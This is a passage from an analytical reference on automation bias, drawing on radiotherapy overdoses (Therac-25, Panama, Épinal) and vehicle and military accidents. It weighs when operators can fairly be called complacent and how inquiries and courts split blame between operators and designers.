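The operator gave the command just as the counter reached zero. The machine fired at full energy with the mirror in the beam's path instead of the target. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, received an estimated 80 to 100 gray instead of 0.86 and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

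The check worked on 255 passes out of 256, so an engineer who tried it a few times would probably have found nothing wrong. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault on the machine and found it only by examining the software. They repaired it by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding to it.

### "Malfunction 54"

At Tyler, the machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed that only 6 of 202 units of radiation had been delivered, which suggested the dose was too low. The machine classed the problem as a minor pause, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, and it fired again.

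The reading was low because the sensors that measured the beam had saturated, meaning the radiation was beyond the range they could measure. The program did not warn about this. At Yakima, the machine had no sensor for the turntable's position.

| Accident | What the patient felt or showed | What the machine displayed | Estimated dose (gray) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | A "red-hot sensation" | Unknown; the printout was switched off | 150–200 |
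| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Burning, like an electric shock | No dose | 130–170 |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Striped reddening on the hip | Unknown | Unknown, but less than in 1987 |
| Tyler, March 1986 | As if someone had poured hot coffee on his back | 6 units of 202 | 165–250 |
| Tyler, April 1986 | "Fire" on the side of his face | Malfunction 54 | Up to about 250 |
| Yakima, January 1987 | A "burning sensation" in the chest | Only the 0.07 gray from two earlier test exposures | 80–100 |

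The doses are rough, because clinics that simulated the faults got very different results.

Operators had learned to expect harmless faults. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator testified that such messages were commonplace. During her training she had heard of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. At Hamilton, the operator pressed "P" four times, and each time the display showed that the patient had received no dose.

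This is alarm fatigue, but weak evidence of automation bias. The operators knew of no earlier overdose, and a reading of no dose is a sensible reason to try again. At Tyler in March, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator had nothing to contradict the reading until the patient got up and pounded on the door.

Patients' complaints were evidence against what the computer showed, but staff often gave them too little weight. At Marietta, a patient told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was not possible. Her doctors kept sending her for treatment on the same machine while they looked for another explanation. They had never seen an overdose of that size, which partly explains their confusion.

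### How the manufacturer answered

The physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

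That claim affected how the hospital at Yakima interpreted the next injury. When a patient developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff considered the machine but also suspected her heating pad. They X-rayed the pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes. AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because of the new safety devices and the claimed improvement.

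The physicist's explanation is closer to automation bias than anything the operators did at the console. The staff saw an injury but discounted its most likely cause because of a number. They were not careless, though, because they had asked the manufacturer, which had far more information and gave them a false answer.

After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none. The centre resumed treatment on 7 April, four days before the second accident.

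The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to retrace what she had typed. They eventually found that the fault appeared only if they edited the prescription quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. AECL's first remedy was a letter asking hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over its contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers.

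The Therac-20 had the same editing fault that killed two people in Tyler. A physicist in Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever new students began using it, and traced this to the unusual ways they edited entries. The fault only blew fuses there because the machine's protective circuits did not rely on the software and prevented the beam from turning on.

### Panama's doubled treatment times

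Between August 2000 and March 2001, 28 patients at Panama's national cancer institute received radiation overdoses because a planning program roughly doubled their treatment times. The treatment machine was working properly. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined the case at the government's request, and the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) explains how the program produced the error.

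Doctors shield healthy tissue by placing blocks in the beam. A physicist traces the outline of each block on a digitising tablet, and the program calculates how long the beam must stay on. The program accepted only four blocks per beam, and one of the doctors wanted five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. They then found they could trace all the blocks together as a single ring-shaped block.

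If they traced the ring's inner edge clockwise and its outer edge anticlockwise, the treatment time was essentially correct. If they traced both edges in the same direction, the program calculated that only half as much radiation would reach a depth of ten centimetres, and doubled the treatment time to compensate. It gave no warning, and its diagram showed the blocks in the right places either way. The manual stated that the direction of an outline made no difference, but this referred to an ordinary outline with one loop.

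A hand calculation would have exposed the error. For one beam on one of the patients, the program gave a time of 1.4 minutes, and the IAEA worked out the dose from the following figures:

- Dose rate: 1.75 gray per minute
- Correction for the size of the beam: 1.05
- Correction for the depth of the tumour: 0.52
- Correction for the tray that held the blocks: 0.982

Multiplying these by 1.4 minutes gives about 1.3 gray for one beam. The other three beams brought the total to 4.5 gray a day, more than twice a typical daily dose. The calculation takes a few minutes and doesn't use the planning program.

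Two physicists at the institute signed each chart as a double check, but they checked only that its figures matched the printout, which they assumed was right. When doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in patients in November 2000 and asked for a review, the physicists rechecked the charts and found no errors. They identified the problem in March 2001 and confirmed it by measuring the dose in a tank of water that stood in for a patient.

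The treatment times were also evidence of the overdoses. The IAEA checked ten other patients, whose times were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 minutes per beam, about half as long as those of the overexposed group. But the institute had only two physicists, and it treated patients from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., often with no doctor there in the evening. Patients had their check-ups at another hospital, usually with a doctor who had not prescribed their treatment, so few people saw both the treatment times and the symptoms.

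An outside check missed the error too. In February 2001, while the institute was still using the new method, auditors tested the planning program with one block, entered in the usual way, and found its doses accurate to within 2.1%. Nobody had told them about the new method, and the institute had no written procedure that would have revealed it.

Eight of the 28 patients had died by the time the experts arrived in May, at least five of them probably from the radiation. The experts expected about three-quarters of the survivors to develop serious complications. More than 28 patients may have been treated wrongly. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, a paper on the work of physicists from the Pan American Health Organization, reports that only 11 of 56 patients with computer-calculated times and partly blocked beams had received acceptable treatment.

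Omitting the hand calculation was a clear case of automation complacency, and the manual had told users to verify results independently. But the program also accepted an entry it could not handle and drew a picture that made the entry look correct. The IAEA criticised both the institute's missing checks and the software, but did not try to assign responsibility.

### The wrong wedge at Épinal

At the Jean Monnet hospital in Épinal, eastern France, 23 men with prostate cancer received overdoses between May 2004 and August 2005. *Enquête sur l'accident de radiothérapie d'Epinal* (Wack, Lalande and Seligman, 2007) summarises in French the official inquiry by the health inspectorate and the nuclear safety authority (ASN). Later accounts, including one from ASN, give the number of patients as 24.

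The hospital used "wedges" to reduce the dose to organs near the prostate. A static wedge is a piece of metal that absorbs part of the beam. A dynamic wedge produces a similar effect by moving one of the machine's shutters during treatment, so there is no metal to absorb the radiation. In May 2004, the hospital began switching from static to dynamic wedges. Staff also had to change a setting in the planning software, and for some patients they did not.

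If a metal wedge lets through 80% of the beam, the machine must deliver 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much radiation to compensate. If staff use that figure with a dynamic wedge, the patient gets 25% too much. Bourguignon (2021) puts the overdose at 20 to 30%, but describes the mix-up the other way round, with plans made for dynamic wedges and treatment given with static ones. That should have produced an underdose, so the inquiry's version is more convincing.

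Before the change, the hospital had two independent checks: a separate calculation of the machine's output, and "in vivo dosimetry", in which a detector on the patient measures the dose. Neither worked with dynamic wedges without modification, and the hospital dropped both instead of adapting them first. It had no urgent reason to make the change so quickly.

Two operators were each shown the new method individually, and one of these demonstrations was wrong. One operator then taught two colleagues and the other taught three, and all of them faithfully repeated what they had learned. They had no suitable manual in French. Wack and colleagues therefore did not hold the operators responsible. It would be wrong to call this automation bias, because the operators were following their training.

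The first symptoms appeared in January 2005, and by August ten men had severe injuries. That summer, one of the doctors and the hospital's only radiotherapy physicist found the error by going back through all the files. The hospital told seven patients but not the other 16, because it wrongly believed they were unharmed. National authorities did not learn of the accident until July 2006, and prosecutors later pursued the doctors, the hospital's director and local health officials, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'éthique médicale en question au procès des surirradiés d'Épinal*.

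The inquiry also found that too many of the hospital's other prostate patients had damage to the rectum. The rate was 30% in 2004 and 19% in 2005, excluding the 23 overdosed men. The radiotherapists called these ordinary complications of treatment. But *L'accident d'Epinal*, a French journal article published in November 2007, reported that another 397 patients had received about 10% too much radiation. The hospital had been taking daily images with the treatment beam to check patients' positions, and these added to the dose.

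### A hand calculation or a measured dose

A correct calculation does not protect a patient if the machine is set up differently from the plan. In New York in 2005, Scott Jerome-Parks received radiation overdoses because a multileaf collimator, a set of movable metal leaves that shapes the beam, was open when it should have shielded him. The computer screen showed that the collimator was open, so staff could have noticed the problem without a second instrument.

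A hand calculation and a measured dose therefore catch different errors:

| Accident | What was wrong | Hand calculation | Measured dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The beam did not match the turntable position | Would miss it, because the prescription was correct | Would catch it, but must stop the beam at once |
| Panama | The program doubled the treatment time | Would catch it | Would catch it |
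| Épinal | The output was calculated for the wrong wedge | Would catch it, if adapted to dynamic wedges | Would catch it, if adapted to dynamic wedges |
| New York | The collimator was open | Would probably miss it, by assuming the leaves were in place | Would catch it in a test before treatment |

A detector on the patient only measures radiation that has already arrived. In Panama and Épinal, treatment was spread over weeks, so a measurement on the first day would have limited the overdose to one session. But the Therac-25 could deliver a fatal dose in less than a second. After the second Yakima accident, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, along with an independent sensor and interlock for the turntable.

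A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a turntable sensor in September 1985, before four of the six accidents. It would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong position. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the corrected prescription required but the beam was too strong. The single-pulse circuit protects against both faults.

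After the Panama accident, the IAEA urged hospitals to check the computer's dose by hand for every patient before the first treatment, and to measure the dose in a test object when a plan was too complicated to check by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned hospitals in *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001), but the notice created no new requirements. France's nuclear safety authority (ASN) lists recommendations to calculate the machine's output twice and to make checks on the delivered dose compulsory, and notes that such checks already existed at the time of the Épinal accident.

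Detectors need regular calibration and trained staff, which the IAEA acknowledged some countries would struggle to provide. A hand calculation is much cheaper, but someone still has to do it for every patient, and the result will almost always match the computer's.

It is hard to tell how often such errors go unnoticed. In 1989, a US congressional watchdog estimated that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals. Wack and colleagues found in 2007 that France had no full record of what happened to patients after radiotherapy, and that what doctors knew about long-term complications came from a few good teams. At Épinal, the radiotherapists did not call their patients back after treatment.

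## When an accident can fairly be put down to automation bias

The physicists in Panama skipped a calculation that takes a few minutes and would have exposed a doubled dose, so "complacency" seems a fair word. Other cases are harder to judge because it isn't obvious how often a ship's officer should compare two receivers that have agreed for years, or how long a captain can attend to a faulty light before he has neglected his instruments. Earl Wiener, who studied automation in cockpits, asked in the title of a 1981 seminar paper whether "complacency" was a useful term in air safety, and researchers still disagree.

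### How often an ideal observer would check

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal observer would have checked the instruments. An operator can't watch several instruments at once, so even the best schedule of checks can miss a failure. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design.

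The ideal rate depends on what a check costs and what a missed failure costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ship's receiver fails silently once in 1,000 hours. A check takes one minute, and each hour of undetected failure does as much harm as 500 lost minutes of work. If the officer checks every *T* hours:

- Checking costs 1/*T* minutes per hour.
- A failure lasts *T*/2 hours on average before he finds it, so the expected harm is 1/1,000 × *T*/2 × 500 = *T*/4 minutes per hour.

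The total is lowest when its two parts are equal, at *T* = 2, so an ideal officer checks every two hours. If a failure would put the ship aground within an hour, he has only an even chance of catching it in time. An investigator who knew only that he had missed it couldn't tell him from an officer who never checked. With a receiver that fails once in 100,000 hours, the best interval rises to 20 hours.

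*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. By that measure, people with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but improved over time. The paper calls this inconsistent with complacency, presumably because growing trust should have made their monitoring worse. Unlike in the ship example, the best schedule in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, so whether people are judged complacent depends partly on the assumptions used to define ideal monitoring.

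The Royal Majesty's displayed position was wrong for about 33 hours. Any sensible schedule would have included a real comparison of the ship's two receivers in that time, so the exact standard for how often the crew should have checked hardly matters. Eastern 401 began its final descent less than three minutes before it crashed, and calling its crew complacent depends on the rule that one pilot should always be watching the instruments.

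### A label or an explanation

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday explanation that passes for science. They argued that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into parts that researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for.

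Investigators can find complacency in accidents involving people who were not supervising a computer. Aerossurance reports that Britain's rail accident investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they reviewed, going back to 2005.

Green also argues that the explanation in the Uber finding is circular. *The danger of losing situation awareness* makes the same criticism of the model in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, and notes that John Flach had warned about such circular models some 15 years earlier.

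Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that a large body of experiments supported three concepts their critics had dismissed: mental workload, trust in automation and "situation awareness" (a person's grasp of what is happening around them). They argued that researchers could define and measure all three. Complacency was not one of the three, although it is closely related to trust.

Experiments on checking are a more direct answer to the critics, because experimenters can count how much information people look at without guessing at their state of mind. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical analysis, describes a study by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%,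 compared with no advice. One reason for the commission errors was that students looked at less of the information they could have used to check the advice.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman warn against using eye-tracking as the only evidence of a pilot's awareness, since a pilot can look at an airspeed figure without taking it in.

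The critics' case, like Green's objection, is weaker if complacency means only checking too little. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to study performance instead of inferred mental states, so the two sides are closer than they sound and now disagree mostly about where to look for causes. Dekker, in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, describes human error as a "symptom of trouble deeper inside the system". *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to his later criticism, keeps the concept of situation awareness but argues that systems rather than people lose it. That fits the case of the Gettysburg well, because some people knew that the IFF equipment was failing but the operators at the screens did not. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, object to treating people as components of a work system at all.

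### What hindsight adds to the evidence

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was. It can make a clue that was faint at the time look like an obvious warning.

Suppose a machine is wrong one time in 1,000, and an odd reading is ten times as likely when the machine is wrong as when it is right. An operator who sees the reading should put the chance of an error at about one in 100. A second, unrelated clue of the same strength raises the chance to about one in 11, and a third such clue raises it to about one in two. Anyone reading the accident report knows from the start that the machine was wrong, so even one clue looks decisive.

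Accident reports also concentrate the evidence, because investigators have to leave out hours of normal readings, and they list the clues together. On the Royal Majesty's bridge, the clues appeared over several hours, among many observations that matched the map.

A fair way to correct for hindsight is to ask how often the same clue turns up when nothing is wrong. Radio calls from fishing boats are common, so the one near the Royal Majesty was weak evidence of a problem. The red lights on Nantucket were strong evidence, even to someone who didn't know what was coming. A dose of 38½ tablets of a common antibiotic is also strong evidence.

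Definitions of automation bias can also depend on hindsight. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income will repay. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent such people, but he follows the rating because the system has usually been accurate. They write that we can call his decision biased if it proves incorrect. But he knew about the gap in the data when he decided, so he gave the rating too much weight whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

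Reiman and Rollenhagen, who write about safety management, point out that major accidents have contradicted accepted ideas about safety until someone explained them in hindsight to fit an existing theory. "Automation bias" is now familiar enough that people could use it to explain accidents in the same way.

### A test with four conditions

The following test is this reference's own, not an established standard. It applies to one person's decision, because several people may mishandle the same output for different reasons. All four conditions have to hold:

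1. The machine's output was wrong, or it gave none when it should have.
2. Contrary evidence was within the operator's reach in time to prevent the harm.
3. The operator gave that evidence less weight or attention than the task required.
4. No simpler explanation suffices, such as a misread display, an impossible workload or no means of checking.

The condition about contrary evidence follows Jovchevski and colleagues, who treat such evidence as part of the concept of automation bias. They count it as accessible only if someone with the operator's expertise could have recognised the conflict with reasonable effort. A reading the operator could have found only by abandoning the rest of her job doesn't qualify.

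The third condition covers both operators who never look at the evidence and those who look and follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call these "weak" and "strong" automation bias. They cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed a machine against their own judgement. Participants had to decide whether to cooperate with another player. Of those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

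Deferring to a machine can be rational, so the comparison in the third condition has to be with what the operator knew at the time about the machine and its limits.

The last condition excludes people who follow a machine for reasons other than trust. In a survey cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment software was especially reliable, but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. It also excludes operators who have no time to check. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some of the targets in Gaza listed by Lavender, an Israeli military AI system. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the wrongful killings resulted from misuse of the system, not automation bias.

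Because any of the four conditions can fail, evidence can rule the label out, which answers Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that nothing could.

### Seven accidents against the test

| Accident | Output wrong or missing | Contrary evidence in time | Too little weight or attention | No simpler explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crews | Yes | Very little for the Tornado; speed data for the F/A-18C | Unclear | No: very little time | Not shown |
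| Vincennes officers | Not for altitude | Yes | Yes | No: they believed colleagues | Fails |
| Minab planners | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear: haste and staff cuts | Possible |
| Royal Majesty's second officer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Tempe operator | Yes, no timely warning | Yes | Yes | Unclear: her phone | Probable complacency |
| Garcia's nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Passes narrowly |
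| Therac-25 operators | Yes | Almost none | No | No: they could not measure the dose | Fails |

Jovchevski and colleagues cite the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias and say that the crews followed the system although they had seen that it was unreliable. But the system's earlier errors did not show that it was wrong this time, and the crews had very little time to check, unlike the southern battery that held its fire.

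On the Vincennes, only the identification team's reliance on a single IFF reply might count as automation bias. Commander Carlson of the Sides is a better candidate, unless he was deferring only to the officer in command and not to the automation.

The missing information about Minab is how planners and commanders made their decisions. A planner's reliance on Maven to flag old data would meet the test for automation bias, but a commander's decision to knowingly go ahead to save time would not. The Pentagon's unpublished report is the most likely place to find out what each person did.

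In the Tempe crash, the video shows how little Vasquez watched the road, but people also look at phones in cars they drive themselves. The automation probably contributed, because her earlier laps had been uneventful. A record of how often she used a phone while driving an ordinary car would be better evidence of whether it did.

Levitt's error only just counts as automation bias, because she had already decided not to disturb the head nurse before she scanned the tablets. The colleagues who dismissed the dose alerts made the opposite mistake of not believing the computer when it was right, which researchers call "disuse".

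The Therac-25's operators had no instrument they could use to check a false reading. The staff at Yakima come closer to showing automation bias, but they trusted the manufacturer's letters rather than anything the machine displayed.

### What a collection of accidents leaves out

Nobody writes a report when an operator follows a machine that is right, and few people write one when the machine is wrong but no harm follows. An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, shows how much this can leave out. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples, with and without an AI system's help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own figure with the system's. This made 38 estimates worse and 29 better, but a record of mishaps would include only the 38.

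Accident files also lack a comparison with the same work done without automation. A 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues made such a comparison, but the researchers had arranged for the automated advice to be wrong. An automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots who used it did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

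Suppose that in service the automated checklist is wrong in 1% of fires, and that pilots who get correct advice shut down the wrong engine 5% of the time. Both figures are invented. In 10,000 fires:

- With the traditional checklist, pilots make 2,500 mistakes.
- With the automated one, they make 75 mistakes after wrong advice and 495 after correct advice, or 570 in all.

Investigators would have 75 accounts of pilots who followed faulty automated advice, and no record of the 1,930 mistakes that pilots avoided. On these assumptions, the automated checklist is worse only if its advice is wrong in more than about 29% of fires, and investigators cannot tell from accident reports how often it is wrong.

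The seven accidents in the table can't be used to estimate a rate either. People had already linked most of them to misplaced trust in a machine, so the share that passes the test can't be applied to accidents in general.

Records of uneventful work would help, such as Uber's videos of its operators on trips when nothing went wrong.

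## How inquiries and courts divided the blame between operator and design

Other people may be responsible for an accident even when the operator trusted a machine too much. Brooke Levitt relied on a barcode scan that could not reveal the wrong dose, but other people had designed the ordering screen that produced that dose. Safety boards, armed services and courts have divided the blame in such cases very differently, partly because they answer different questions.

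### Five official findings

| Accident | Main cause named | Design or organisational factors named | Changes recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | No single cause | Broad missile criteria, firing doctrine and training, missing IFF codes, an isolated battery | RAF: check IFF after take-off and improve the cockpit warning. US Army: give operators more control |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew errors under the stress of combat, with the main responsibility on Iran | Displays that made altitude hard to follow | US Navy: improve the displays and prepare crews for stress |
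| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction | Inadequate international standards | Shipping and equipment companies: train officers, compare independent positions and make alarms persist |
| Tempe, 2018 | The operator's failure to monitor the road and the system | Uber's risk assessment, oversight and lack of measures against complacency; Arizona's weak oversight | Uber: complete its safety management system. Regulators: review companies' safety plans before tests |
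| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot's steering out of the lane, and the driver's distraction and overreliance | Ineffective monitoring of the driver | Tesla: limit where Autopilot works and monitor drivers better. Phone makers: block distracting functions during driving |

The last three findings come from the NTSB, which presented the causes differently each time. In the Royal Majesty case, it listed the officers first in the probable cause but also included the cruise line and the design of the bridge system. In the Mountain View case, it listed the car first. The Tempe finding was the only one that left both the company and the design out of the probable cause.

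The board can recommend changes but can't order them. After the Williston crash, it asked Tesla and other carmakers to stop drivers from using driver assistance in conditions the systems weren't designed for. Sumwalt (2019) told a US Senate committee in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that five manufacturers had described steps they were taking. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to its system, because the driver decides where to use it. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, had no plans to check whether manufacturers complied. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Delray Beach, Florida, in circumstances Sumwalt called very similar to Williston's.

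### Why the operator often comes first

An accident usually has many causes, each of which was necessary for it to happen. In the Tempe crash, these plausibly include Rafaela Vasquez's use of her phone, Uber's removal of the second operator, the disabling of the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, the software's treatment of jaywalkers, and Elaine Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Changing any one of them might have saved Herzberg, so showing that a cause was necessary doesn't establish that it should be ranked first.

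Investigators who must give the probable cause in one sentence and the contributing factors in another have to choose what to name as the cause. The operator's lapse is a strong candidate because it comes just before the harm and is often the easiest thing to prove. Video and phone records showed what Vasquez was doing. A second person in the car would plausibly have kept her attentive, but records could not show this because she was alone.

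The format does not require this order, as Mountain View shows. In that crash, Autopilot steered the Tesla towards the barrier, whereas Uber's car failed to stop for someone ahead of it. A machine's active mistake may be easier to name as a cause than its failure to act, although the board did not give this as its reason.

There is a good case for the format, because if a report gave 20 causes equal weight, readers would not know which ones the investigators thought mattered most. The order of the causes also doesn't determine who has to change. The Tempe investigation produced six recommendations. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019) lists the recipients as NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators and Uber, with none addressed to the operators. US law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for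 damages, so the cause listed first should not decide who pays damages.

The public may still read the order as a ranking of blame. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that the board had found Vasquez's failure to be the "main cause". ISHN wrote that the same finding put most of the blame on Uber. The format does not convey the division of blame clearly if two news outlets can draw opposite conclusions from it.

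In 1974, Jerome Lederer, a leading aviation accident investigator, argued that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident occurred. He wanted categories that recorded how people and machines had interacted, such as pilot error "induced by design of aircraft" (quoted in Madeleine Clare Elish, *Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). That category might suit the crash of Asiana 214, because many pilots of the same type of aircraft misunderstood its autothrottle. To use it, however, investigators would have to show that the design had induced the error, which is harder than showing that a pilot made one.

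### Discipline and prosecution

The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Vincennes shootdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that the crew's errors, even taken together, had not been decisive. He and Admiral Crowe blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a gun battle and ignore repeated warnings. They cleared the crew without blaming the equipment, since the investigators had found that Aegis was "working exceptionally well".

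The investigators recommended a letter of censure for Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who was coordinating the ship's air defences. The letter would not have gone into his personnel file, but Carlucci thought the publicity would make it a punishment anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that an officer had already received such a letter and that Carlucci ordered its withdrawal. The United States offered the victims' families compensation without accepting blame, and agreed in 1996 to pay them $61.8 million.

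In Arizona, prosecutors charged the operator and not the company. The county attorney's office responsible for Tempe had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County. In a March 2019 letter, Polk wrote that her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019; Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Fortune (2019) reported that Polk also urged police to investigate Vasquez further, and that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. Polk's decision came eight months before the NTSB published its criticism of Uber's safety culture.

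Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation from that date. It left the offence "undesignated", so a court can later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour.

RaDonda Vaught, a Tennessee nurse, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and she received three years' probation. Her hospital faced no criminal charges, although its dispensing cabinet had let her remove the drug with an override.

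In the radiotherapy cases, courts convicted people who had not been operating the treatment machines. A court in Panama convicted two physicists in 2004 over the doubled treatment times. In January 2013, a Paris court convicted two radiotherapists and the hospital's physicist over the Épinal overdoses, and acquitted the hospital's director and the health officials. The operators who had set up the wrong wedges were not convicted, and the official inquiry had already cleared them.

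### The Key Largo crash and the verdict against Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, which a criminal verdict or a statement of probable cause does not do. A federal jury in Miami did so in August 2025 in a case over a crash in Key Largo, Florida.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

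The jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that jurors faulted the driver-assistance system for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending.

The money did not follow the percentages:

| Part of the award | Amount | Who pays under this verdict |
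|---|---|---|
| McGee's 67% of $129 million in compensation | About $86.4 million | Nobody |
| Tesla's 33% of the same sum | About $42.6 million | Tesla |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | Tesla |

McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share, according to The Express Tribune (2025). *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* explains that he had already settled a separate lawsuit. Tesla therefore owes all of the roughly $243 million, although the jury gave it the smaller share of the fault. Most of that sum is meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victims.

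Tesla disputed the total. Before the trial, the two sides had agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla applied the limit to its own share of the compensation, which would give $129 million in punitive damages and $172 million overall. The plaintiffs applied it to the compensation for all parties, which would allow up to $387 million in punitive damages and leave the $200 million award intact. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the full verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

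In a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes three missing features that the plaintiffs had called defects:

- "Geofencing", which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- A camera to check that he was watching the road
- Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

In the brief, the Chamber and the other business groups say that none of these was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a car by the technology of its time. They add that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms, and that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver-assistance features, and their strongest point is that an ordinary driver would not expect the car to stop itself in that situation.

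The argument is weaker on geofencing. The NTSB had asked Tesla for such a limit in 2017, two years before the crash, and Sumwalt testified in 2019 that systems of this kind could already identify the type of road they were on, though that doesn't show that geofencing was standard. Geofencing also might not have saved Benavides Leon, since McGee might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car too. The plaintiffs answer that Tesla had misled him about how safe Autopilot was, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

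Tesla's appeal was still open in November 2026, when the company again blamed the crash on McGee's recklessness, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. Marquette University Law School had warned in *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) that the award might be reduced or overturned on appeal.

The case is also unusual. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar suits against Tesla had been dismissed or settled, and that the company had refused to settle this one for $60 million. Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, the Mountain View driver, in 2024. Settlements may compensate families without establishing how much the company was at fault.

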